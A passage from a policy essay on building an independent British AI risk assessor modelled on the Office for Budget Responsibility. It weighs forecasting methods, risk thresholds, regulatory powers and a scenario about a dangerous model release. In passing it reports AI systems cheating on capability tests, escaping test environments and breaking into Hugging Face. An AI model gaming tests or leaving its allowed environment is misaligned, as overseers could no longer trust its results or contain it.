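| 75 | 0.47 | 0.02 | 22 to 1 |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that the yearly chance of catastrophe stays the same. Ten years without a catastrophe from the models of 2026 would reveal little about the models of 2036. A catastrophe would be more informative, favouring the 5% estimate by five to one in the year it happened, but the assessment is meant to help prevent one.

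Nuclear engineers deal with the same difficulty by splitting an accident into steps. An AI assessor could try this for a biological attack. Suppose there is a 20% chance in a given year that a capable group tries to use a model, a 50% chance that the safeguards fail to stop it, and a 10% chance that the attack then succeeds. Multiplying these gives a 1% chance of a successful attack that year. But if each figure could be half or double the true one, the true chance could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 8%. The exercise is still worth doing because it lets a critic dispute one step instead of the whole conclusion, and tests can improve the estimate for the safeguards, though not for how many groups will try.

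### Forecasts that can be scored

An assessor can build a record by forecasting smaller questions that have answers within months. In 1950 the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a simple way to score such forecasts. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probabilities a forecaster gave and the outcomes, with an outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and somebody who answered 50% to everything would score 0.25.

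In this invented example, two assessors answer three questions about the next six months.

| Question | Assessor A | Assessor B | Result | A's penalty | B's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a model complete a standard cyberattack exercise in most attempts? | 80% | 60% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Will experts need over 20 hours to break the next major model's safeguards? | 30% | 50% | No | 0.09 | 0.25 |
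| Will developers report more than five escapes from test environments? | 60% | 50% | Yes | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Average | | | | 0.10 | 0.22 |

Assessors minimise their expected penalty under this rule by reporting the probability they believe. An assessor who thinks an event has an 80% chance, and says so, can expect a penalty of 0.16 (an 80% chance of 0.04 plus a 20% chance of 0.64). Reporting 100% instead would raise the expected penalty to 0.20, and reporting 50% would raise it to 0.25. But the rule does not solve the problem of rare events. In a year without a catastrophe, a 1% forecast of one incurs a penalty of 0.0001 and a 5% forecast incurs 0.0025, a difference that would be too small to notice among the scores on other questions.

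The OBR's probabilities can be scored this way. Steel reported that in October 2021 the OBR put the chance of a current surplus in 2024-25 at 61%, and the chance that underlying debt would fall that year as a share of the economy at 54%. Neither happened, so the penalties were 0.37 and 0.29, both worse than the score for always saying 50%. These scores are weak evidence of poor forecasting, because both targets covered the same year and the same energy shock, and the OBR had to assume that policy would not change. It takes dozens of forecasts to test whether events a forecaster calls 60% likely happen about 60% of the time.

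AISI already produces estimates that it could turn into forecasts. In February 2026, it estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Three months earlier, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, its estimate had been eight months. Over a year, task length would grow 2.8-fold at the eight-month rate and 5.9-fold at the 4.7-month rate, so one year of results could do much to show which estimate was closer. AISI had described eight months as an upper bound, so the later estimate did not contradict it. But if AISI had published a range for the following spring, everyone could have seen how far progress had exceeded its expectations.

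Forecasts need to be scored against a fixed measure, which is harder to find in AI than in public finance. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found in 2026 that letting agents use more computing power changes their scores and how fast the frontier appears to move. It also found cheating in all of its cyber capability tests. Tests of safeguards have a similar weakness. In February AISI introduced an automated way of breaking the best-defended systems, so a forecast in hours of expert effort means little unless it states which tools the experts may use. The assessor should fix these conditions before it makes a forecast. Another institute or a university should run the deciding test, because an assessor that tests its own forecasts could make them come true by putting more or less effort into the test.

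A good score would not settle the largest doubt, because an assessor could be excellent at predicting test results and poor at judging whether a terrorist will use a model. The record would be more useful as a warning, since people have good reason to doubt an assessor's reassurances about what new models will lead to if those models keep surprising it.

### Who should set the threshold?

The OBR can report a 56% chance of success only because ministers have defined success. No British minister has defined it for AI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee put "missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds" first among the ten gaps it identified. It concluded that government, accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept.

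For now, companies set their own standards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that nine developers had set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise to take extra precautions, but few policies relied heavily on numerical tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many of the thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable", which nobody can measure. Some companies had also weakened their frameworks, and without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders could not easily tell whether a change was justified. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI proposed to help the industry develop standards and said it was not seeking to mandate requirements.

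This is unusual for a dangerous technology. CFG, a European think tank, looked at nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation, and found that government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for instance, generally treats a one in 10,000 yearly chance of death as the most risk an industrial site should impose on a member of the public. Engineers can apply that limit because they have long records of how often valves and pumps fail.

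Ministers set the fiscal target and the OBR measures against it, but this arrangement would be harder to copy for AI. The OBR can forecast the current surplus that ministers want, while an AI assessor could only examine things that might lead to the mass killing they want to prevent. If ministers set the limit as a one in 10,000 yearly chance of catastrophe, nobody could tell whether they had met it, since even a 1% yearly risk would probably produce ten years without a catastrophe. If they set it as a test score, the assessor could measure it easily but would have to tell ministers which score was dangerous, and so would be close to setting the target as well as judging it.

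A workable compromise would separate the value judgement from the technical one. Ministers would state the harm they want to prevent and how much risk of it they would accept, and the Commons would vote on both. The assessor would publish, with reasons, the test results it would treat as exceeding that limit. Ministers could reject the assessor's choice of results, but only in public and with reasons. AIGI (2025), a research group at Oxford, argued that defining an "unacceptable" level of risk forces people to decide how much they will accept. Ministers might not want to do this, because a written statement accepting any risk of mass death will be quoted against them after an accident.

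They would also have to choose how sure they want to be. The fiscal mandate requires only a better than even chance of success, which is reasonable because a chancellor who misses the target can raise taxes the next year. Nobody would accept a 56% chance that a model won't help to kill thousands of people. Raising the chance of meeting the mandate from 56% to 70% would take another £35 billion of surplus in the target year. For AI, greater confidence would mean later releases and lost uses, including some in medicine and defence against hackers. Elected politicians should weigh those losses against the danger, and the assessor can help by estimating how much would be lost for each extra degree of safety.

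### Two forecasts a year

A threshold is of little use if the assessment comes after the model's release. The OBR based its October economic forecast on energy prices from the ten working days to 19 August and published it ten weeks later. By then, oil and gas prices for future delivery were near the top of their range since the Middle East conflict began. The March forecast became outdated even faster because the OBR finished it just before the conflict started. The OBR responds to this problem by publishing scenarios for different energy prices and a monthly commentary on the latest public finance figures.

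Official work on AI has struggled more to keep pace. GO-Science drew up its first set of scenarios in 2023 but did not publish them until April 2025. AISI's Trends Report covered models released up to October 2025, and by late November 2026 AISI had not listed a second. AISI reports on individual models much more quickly. In 2026 it published evaluations of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in the spring, Kimi K3 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Developers can release models faster than that, as Anthropic did in September.

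An assessor could publish two full assessments a year, as the OBR does, and add a short note after each major model release. The note would give the model's results on a small, fixed set of tests and state whether the assessor's latest forecasts still held. It would also have to list the tests that the assessor had not yet run. AISI has built a tool that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough, which would help to reduce the testing needed for each note.

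The pace of AI has one advantage for an assessor, which is that forecasts can be checked sooner. The OBR gave the government a 56% chance of meeting its target, but nobody will know until 2030 whether it did, and that will be a single result. An AI assessor that published 20 six-month forecasts with each full assessment would have 80 results after two years.

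## When does an assessor need a regulator's powers?

When the OBR reports that a budget will miss its target, the Chancellor can raise a tax or cut spending within weeks, so the OBR does not need the power to order either. A minister who read that a new AI model was dangerous could do less, because no British law gives anyone a clear power to halt the release of a frontier model. Parliament would have to decide whether anyone should have that power, and then whether it should go to the assessor.

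### The case for keeping AISI out of enforcement

In September 2024 the press reported that the new Labour government was drafting an AI bill that would have made companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and turned AISI into an arm's-length body. The Tony Blair Institute published its paper, written with academics from Oxford and Cambridge, to influence that bill. The institute wanted AISI to develop tests and standards, and to report publicly on whether companies kept their commitments, but not to punish those that broke them. It argued that companies cooperated with AISI because they respected it as a technical body like the National Physical Laboratory, and that they would stop trusting AISI if it became a regulator.

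The people consulted for the paper included Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and policy staff from Microsoft and Meta, though the Institute noted that they did not necessarily endorse all of it. They knew better than most what would make their companies less open, but they also had an interest in an AISI that could not penalise those companies.

The Institute suggested the National Data Guardian as a model. The Guardian advises the health service in England on how to use patients' data. A 2018 Act gives the post its legal basis, and hospitals must take the Guardian's guidance into account. The Guardian cannot fine a hospital that misuses records, but the Information Commissioner's Office can. The Guardian can do without powers because a regulator that has them covers the same ground, and AISI has no such partner. The Guardian is also less well protected than the head of the OBR, because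 the health secretary can appoint the Guardian without MPs' consent.

The Tony Blair Institute accepted that companies often ignore voluntary codes when nobody monitors and enforces them, and that the government would need some means of intervening if the risk became high enough. It preferred to start by clarifying what existing regulators should do, and thought a new regulator for frontier AI might eventually be necessary. Until then, secretaries of state could impose penalties based on AISI's evidence, with safeguards to keep politics out of the decision.

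Later events have weakened part of this case. In 2024 the Institute judged that frontier models posed only limited risks to cyber security, biosecurity and national security, and so did not yet justify restrictive rules. Since then a model has completed AISI's simulated attack on a computer network, and OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face. The Institute also pointed out that an earlier government body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, was supposed to become independent and never did, and it urged ministers not to let the same happen to AISI. Two years later AISI was still part of a government department.

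### Which of the ten gaps need a regulator?

In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called AISI's work invaluable but found that voluntary cooperation could not guarantee access to models, disclosure of incidents or "action when public and company safety assessments differ". Only some of the ten gaps it listed would require a regulator to fill them.

| Who could fill the gap | Gaps the Committee found |
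|---|---|
| Ministers and Parliament | Definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds |
| An assessor that can demand information from companies | Access to models; independent verification of safety claims; incident reporting |
| A regulator | Controls on training, containment and use inside the company; safety evidence before release; a power to restrict or halt deployment; safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse |
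| The courts | Liability and redress; protection for whistleblowers |

An exact copy of the OBR would not fully close any of these gaps, because the OBR can demand information only from government. An assessor that could also demand information from companies could close three of them, if a court or another body penalised companies that refused.

The Committee proposed five approaches that would work together: laws aimed at known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. It did not expect one institution to solve the whole problem.

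Others have asked more directly for a regulator. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarised a July report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society. The report praised AISI's technical ability but described its testing as disconnected from regulatory action. The institute wanted a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when they caused harm. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) reported in September that Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wanted a new oversight body "with teeth" covering the whole AI supply chain.

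The main alternative is to rely on existing regulators. Lord Harper, a former Conservative minister, told the House of Lords in June that he opposed a single AI regulator (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He wanted existing regulators to apply common principles and balance them against their duties to support growth and innovation. This makes sense for a tool that reads X-rays, because the medicines regulator already understands hospitals.

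It works less well for a general-purpose model that can help someone make a virus. Ofcom regulates some chatbots as online services, and the Health and Safety Executive inspects laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, but neither clearly has the job of stopping a model's release. Funding is also a problem. According to the Tony Blair Institute, the government in 2024 had set aside £400 million for AISI up to the end of the decade and £10 million to improve existing regulators' skills. Greg Clark, who then chaired the Commons science committee, told Computer Weekly he worried that regulators could not match the big developers' resources.

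### A licensing regulator

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would turn AISI itself into the regulator. Companies would need one of three licences:

- a training licence to train a model with more than 10^25 calculations, for which they would have to show how they would control the risks and shut the system down
- a compute licence to run a data centre capable of more than 10^17 calculations a second, for which they would have to track their chips and check who their customers were
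- an application licence to build a product on a licensed model, which would be automatic unless the product made the model significantly more capable

The second threshold is low. A data centre that only just met it would take a little over three years to reach the training threshold. About a hundred of the leading AI chips of 2023 would be enough to cross the second threshold, so the regulator would have to license many universities and businesses that are nowhere near the frontier.

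ControlAI would also ban certain abilities in models of any size: surpassing human intelligence in general tasks, leaving their assigned environments, and improving other AI systems. AISI's directors told the Prime Minister in November that AI companies were already using AI to build their next models. On a plain reading of the ban, the regulator would on its first day have to prohibit the normal way of working at the leading companies, most of which are in America.

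The great advantage of a licence is that it applies before anybody trains the model. An assessor that examines a finished model can't prevent an accident during training, or the theft of the weights before release. But ControlAI's plan would have concentrated a lot of authority in a new regulator. The regulator's AI Security Board, advised by a group of scientists, would have set the thresholds and could have ordered the shutdown of a model. ControlAI called this regulator independent but placed it under DSIT, the department that promoted AI at the time. If Parliament had adopted the plan, the regulator would have had far more power than the OBR and, unless the Act added protections, less independence.

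### What the government wants

The government once favoured legislation. In January 2025 it agreed with MPs that Britain needed a law specifically for AI, and promised to consult soon on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models (SCL, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, 2025). Britain still had no such law when the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported almost two years later.

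Ministers sounded more open to one in the autumn of 2026. On 23 September Narayan wrote to Liam Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On 12 October he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and set out measures, which the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes. The government would look at how organisations could report serious AI incidents and near misses, using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill already before Parliament. It would also plan for emergencies involving AI agents. Narayan told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", but he had no legal power to make them obey.

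The Bill is mainly about protecting essential services. It toughens the security rules for organisations such as hospitals and energy companies, extends them to data centres, and requires serious attacks to be reported within 24 hours. Under a reporting rule built on this system, the government would learn when an AI agent had damaged a British hospital, but might not learn of a near miss inside a laboratory in California.

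In mid-October the government tabled a much broader clause to the Bill, Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. It would give the government wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. On that description, the clause would reverse the OBR's design. The 2011 Act made an assessor independent and gave it no power over anyone outside government, whereas the clause would give ministers power over companies and leave the assessor inside their own department.

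On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, put four principles to the Liaison Committee as the start of an international agreement. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about the risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks. Burnham added, according to the transcript Byrne published, that these experts might work inside the companies. The fourth principle was that AI should do good and stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

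An assessor could carry out much of the second and third principles. The first could require a regulator, depending on who is supposed to step in, which Burnham did not specify. The Prime Minister's Office announced that he would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. He would also chair a new Cabinet committee to pursue AI's opportunities and manage its dangers.

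Six days later Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, rejected a law requiring independent tests of frontier models, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him telling the BBC that a law would be counterproductive if Britain then "lost access to the frontier models". He also thought AI safety was "not something any one country could pass a law for". This is hard to reconcile with a clause that would let the government test foreign companies' systems, unless ministers want the power but hope never to use it.

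Reynolds's worry is reasonable, as Meta's decision to withhold a model from the European Union in 2024 suggests, but it is an objection to putting duties on companies. An Act modelled on the OBR's would put duties on ministers and the assessor, and requiring a minister to publish a report would give no developer a reason to leave Britain. Reynolds's argument therefore counts against a regulator, and to a lesser extent against an assessor that can demand companies' records, but hardly at all against making AISI independent.

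### Would powers cost the assessor its sources?

Aviation lends some support to the Tony Blair Institute's fear, because American pilots were reluctant to report mistakes to the agency that could punish them. Finance is a better comparison for large companies, and the evidence there suggests the opposite. British financial firms must be open and cooperative with their regulators, including by volunteering anything a regulator would reasonably expect to know. In 2010 the insurer Prudential did not tell the Financial Services Authority (FSA) that it planned to buy a large Asian rival. The FSA learned of the plan after it leaked to the press, and fined Prudential £30 million in 2013.

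A rule like that would help an AI assessor get information it does not know to ask for, which was the OBR's problem in 2024. But Prudential needed the regulator's permission to do business in its home country, whereas an American AI developer could do without British customers. The threat of a fine would therefore work better on Google DeepMind than on a company with only a sales office in London.

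AISI's lack of powers has not kept its access secure either. It lost access to new models because of a White House request in September 2026, not because companies had stopped trusting it. Any power that provoked the US government could make such interruptions more likely, but so could a change in that government's attitude.

The type of power probably matters more than whether the assessor has any. A company that must already write a safety report loses little by giving it to an assessor that can fine it for lying. Letting the assessor's staff sit among its engineers and read their messages is a much bigger step if those staff can also stop a product launch. An engineer who might mention an odd test result to a visiting scientist would be more careful with an inspector, and the company's lawyers would insist on that caution.

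An assessor with a regulator's powers might also become less candid. An assessor can report that the evidence is thin but worrying, as AISI's directors did in their letter to Burnham. But a regulator that orders a company to halt a product has to defend the order in court, where the company's lawyers will quote any doubts it has expressed. Over time, its scientists could learn to leave out their doubts, or to keep quiet about dangers they could not yet prove.

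### Judging and enforcing in one body

A regulator that approves a product gains a stake in the product being safe. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia. America's Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft, estimated that about 15 more fatal crashes could follow over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix the fault. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In March 2019 another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day, Britain the day after that, and the FAA a day later.

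The FAA had both power and information. But admitting that the aircraft should not fly also meant admitting that the agency had been wrong to certify it, and nobody can say how much that influenced the decision. Britain separates air accident investigation from aircraft regulation partly because an investigator may need to conclude that the regulator made a mistake.

ControlAI's regulator would have the same difficulty. If it licensed a model that later helped a terrorist, the investigators would be colleagues of the people who had granted the licence. AISI could have a mild form of the problem even without any powers. It is drafting international standards for AI safety, and if developers adopt them, AISI will have to judge whether models built to its own standards are safe. The OBR avoids this because it does not write the fiscal targets.

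Separating assessment from regulation also has drawbacks. Before the financial crisis, the Bank of England published reports on the stability of the whole financial system, and the Financial Services Authority (FSA) supervised individual banks. The Bank's reports described the system as resilient but warned that investors were taking too little account of risk. The FSA, not the Bank, could order a bank to change its practices, but it did not make Northern Rock reduce the lender's dependence on short-term borrowing. In September 2007, customers queued outside Northern Rock's branches to withdraw their savings.

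Parliament responded by giving the warnings some force. Since 2013 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee has been able to direct the financial regulators on certain matters. It can also make recommendations to them, and they must either comply or explain publicly why they have not. The Bank is much larger and older than any AI assessor would be. It also now houses one of the two regulators, so Britain has less separation between assessor and regulator than it had before the crisis. But a comply-or-explain rule does not require the two to be in the same institution.

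Staffing is a more practical obstacle to having a separate assessor and regulator for AI. A regulator that could not hire enough people able to test frontier models would have to take the assessor's findings on trust. That might be acceptable if it could ask a few outside experts to check the findings before it acted.

### When a report comes too late

The OBR can rely on persuasion because most fiscal mistakes take years to do their damage. Even in 2022, when the damage took days, the Bank of England could buy gilts to limit it. Some harms from AI would happen too fast for an assessor to publish a finding, for newspapers to report it and for public pressure to build.

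A rough calculation with invented figures shows when an order to delay a release would be worth its cost. Suppose a model gives real help in making a virus, creating a 2% chance over the following year of an attack that would kill 10,000 people. The expected toll is 200 deaths. British officials value preventing a death at roughly £2 million when they decide whether to pay for a safer road, so the expected loss is £400 million. Suppose also that delaying the release by a week costs the developer and its customers £70 million.

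If the developer runs the model on its own computers, it can add a filter after release. If it releases on time and fixes the fault a week later, the public is exposed to about a week of that year's risk, an expected loss of about £8 million. Delaying the release would cost more than that. If the developer publishes the weights, nobody can repair the copies that people download, so a delay that led to a fix would save the whole £400 million. The delay would be worth ordering even if the finding had only a one-in-five chance of being right.

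This is why the Committee listed irreversible releases as a separate gap. But for a closed model, whether the delay is worthwhile depends heavily on the size of the possible disaster. If the attack would kill a million people, the expected loss from a week's exposure would be about £770 million, and the delay would be well worth it. An attacker could also save instructions obtained from the model during that week and use them long after the developer had added the filter.

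Short delays are easier to justify than bans, because a week's delay does little harm compared with the worst outcomes and gives other experts time to repeat the test. Similarly, the Competition and Markets Authority, which regulates mergers, can order two companies to keep their businesses separate while it investigates, without first proving that the merger would harm anyone.

However, a British order has limited reach abroad. The Tony Blair Institute warned that measures that only slow or restrict a model's release in Britain do little for safety, and that Britain could hardly block a worldwide release by itself. A virus made abroad with the model's help could still reach Britain, and cyberattacks often come from other countries too.

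### Making ministers answer

The Climate Change Committee shows how Parliament can strengthen an assessor without giving it power to issue orders. Under the Climate Change Act 2008, its experts advise the government on carbon budgets, which are legal limits on Britain's emissions over five-year periods. Ministers who set a different limit from the one the committee recommends must publish their reasons. The committee reports to Parliament on progress by 30 June each year, and the government must reply by 15 October.

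Ministers set the first six carbon budgets at the levels the committee recommended, but they have been slower to do what the budgets require. In July 2024 the committee found that credible plans covered only a third of the cuts needed to meet Britain's 2030 target. The High Court ruled against the government's climate plans in 2022 and 2024, but it could do so only because the Act also sets binding targets and requires ministers to have policies for meeting them. A court would have much less to enforce if the law required a response to an AI assessor but set no limit on risk.

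The government's replies to the OBR's report on long-term risks have dwindled, which is a further warning that an AI assessor could receive token answers. An AI Act could make such answers harder to give by requiring a named minister to accept or reject each recommendation, with reasons, and by giving MPs a debate on the reply. It would also need much shorter deadlines than the climate timetable, which allows 107 days between report and reply. In that time, a developer could release a dangerous model and replace it with another.

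### A required assessment

Section 4A of the 2011 Act suggests another design. It requires the Treasury to request an OBR report before a minister announces a very large tax or spending measure. The closest equivalent for AI would apply to the government's own decisions. Before a minister put a frontier model into hospitals or tax offices, for example, the department would have to request a report from the assessor. The minister could still sign the contract if the report was bad.

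Parliament could extend the same idea to companies. A developer would have to notify the assessor 28 days before releasing a frontier model in Britain and wait for the report, but could then release the model whatever the report concluded. If the assessor had not finished after 28 days, the developer could go ahead anyway, so a shortage of testers could not block a release. Urgent security fixes would need an exemption, much as section 4A exempts temporary emergency measures.

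This would let the assessor delay a release but not block it, which suits an assessor that is often unsure. It would still need some enforcement, because a company that released early would otherwise face no penalty. A court could impose the fine, so the assessor would not have to become a regulator. Reynolds would object that a company might decide not to release in Britain at all, and a 28-day wait in a fast-moving market gives it some reason to do so.

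### An assessor beside a regulator

If Parliament created a power to halt releases, it could give that power to a separate regulator and let the assessor's findings trigger its use. AISI already speaks to Ofcom often and gives existing regulators a deeper understanding of models before release, according to a government witness in evidence published by the UK Parliament. But Ofcom has no known duty to act on what AISI tells it, and outsiders cannot see what it did with a warning. Requiring the regulator to act within a fixed time, or publish its reasons for not acting, would fix both problems.

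The Tony Blair Institute's interim scheme is a simpler version that replaces the regulator with a secretary of state. It would be quick to set up and would leave the decision to someone voters can remove. But the minister may also be seeking investment from the company being assessed. Publishing the assessor's evidence would help, because a minister who ignored a clear finding would have to defend that in Parliament.

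The courts could also give a report some force. If Parliament adopted the Committee's idea of a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a company that released a model after an official warning would struggle to persuade a judge that it had not foreseen the danger. Companies would therefore risk paying damages if they ignored the assessor, even if it had not ordered them to do anything. That risk would most deter companies that expect to survive a disaster and have to pay the damages.

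### A dangerous model due out in a week

To see how much these differences matter, suppose that on a Monday testers find that a new model gives people with basic training in biology serious help in making a dangerous virus. The developer is American, has an office in London and plans to release the model the following Monday, running it on its own computers. It gave the testers access voluntarily and disputes their finding.

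| Design | Who learns of it | Who may speak | Who must act | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI today | AISI, the developer, and the ministers and agencies AISI tells | AISI, if ministers do not object | Nobody | No deadline |
| A copy of the OBR | The assessor and the developer, then the public once there is a report | The assessor, without anyone's approval | Nobody, once the assessor has published its report | No deadline |
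| A copy of the OBR with a duty to respond | The same people | The assessor, then the responsible minister | The minister, who must answer but may refuse to intervene | Three days after the report |
| A regulator | The regulator and the developer, then a tribunal if the company appeals | The regulator, within the law on confidentiality | The developer, which must hold back the release in Britain | As soon as it receives the order |

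Under the present system, AISI's director would probably tell the developer and the Cabinet Office that afternoon. Ministers could ask the company to wait, ask the US government to press it to do so, or warn the public. Most developers would delay, because a company that ignored such a warning would risk ruin if an attack followed. If this one refused, the government could try emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. These require a serious threat that existing law cannot deal with, and they lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them. Ministers made no such regulations even during the Covid-19 pandemic. The public might not learn of any of this until much later.

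The chair of an assessor modelled on the OBR could publish a warning on Wednesday without anyone's permission. Before the release, the warning would do little to help attackers, who could not yet use the model, and it would give hospitals, foreign governments and the developer's own customers five days to object. But if the company released the model on Monday anyway, the assessor would have pointed attackers to it. A warning that failed to stop the release could therefore do more harm than silence, so the chair would have to guess how the company would react before deciding when to publish.

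Under the duty to respond, a minister would have to reply by Saturday. The minister might announce emergency regulations, or side with the developer and explain why. Either answer would be on the record, which gives an ambitious politician a strong reason to take the finding seriously. But if Parliament had created no power to halt a release, the minister might have to report that the government had asked the company to stop and the company had refused.

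A regulator could order the developer on Tuesday to hold back the release, and could keep the reason secret while the developer built a filter. The developer would probably obey in Britain, where it has staff and customers, but might still release the model in America on Monday. If the testers had made a mistake, the regulator would have denied British businesses a week or more of access, and it would be more hesitant to issue the next order. If it had approved the same model a month earlier, it would also have to admit that its approval was wrong.

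Suppose instead that the developer is Chinese, has no British office and plans to publish the weights. No British order would bind it, and people around the world would have copied the model by Monday evening. The useful response would be to prepare. Companies that make DNA to order could check their customers more strictly, and laboratories could watch for the virus. They would need to hear about the danger before Monday, but under the present system they would only if AISI or a minister chose to tell them.
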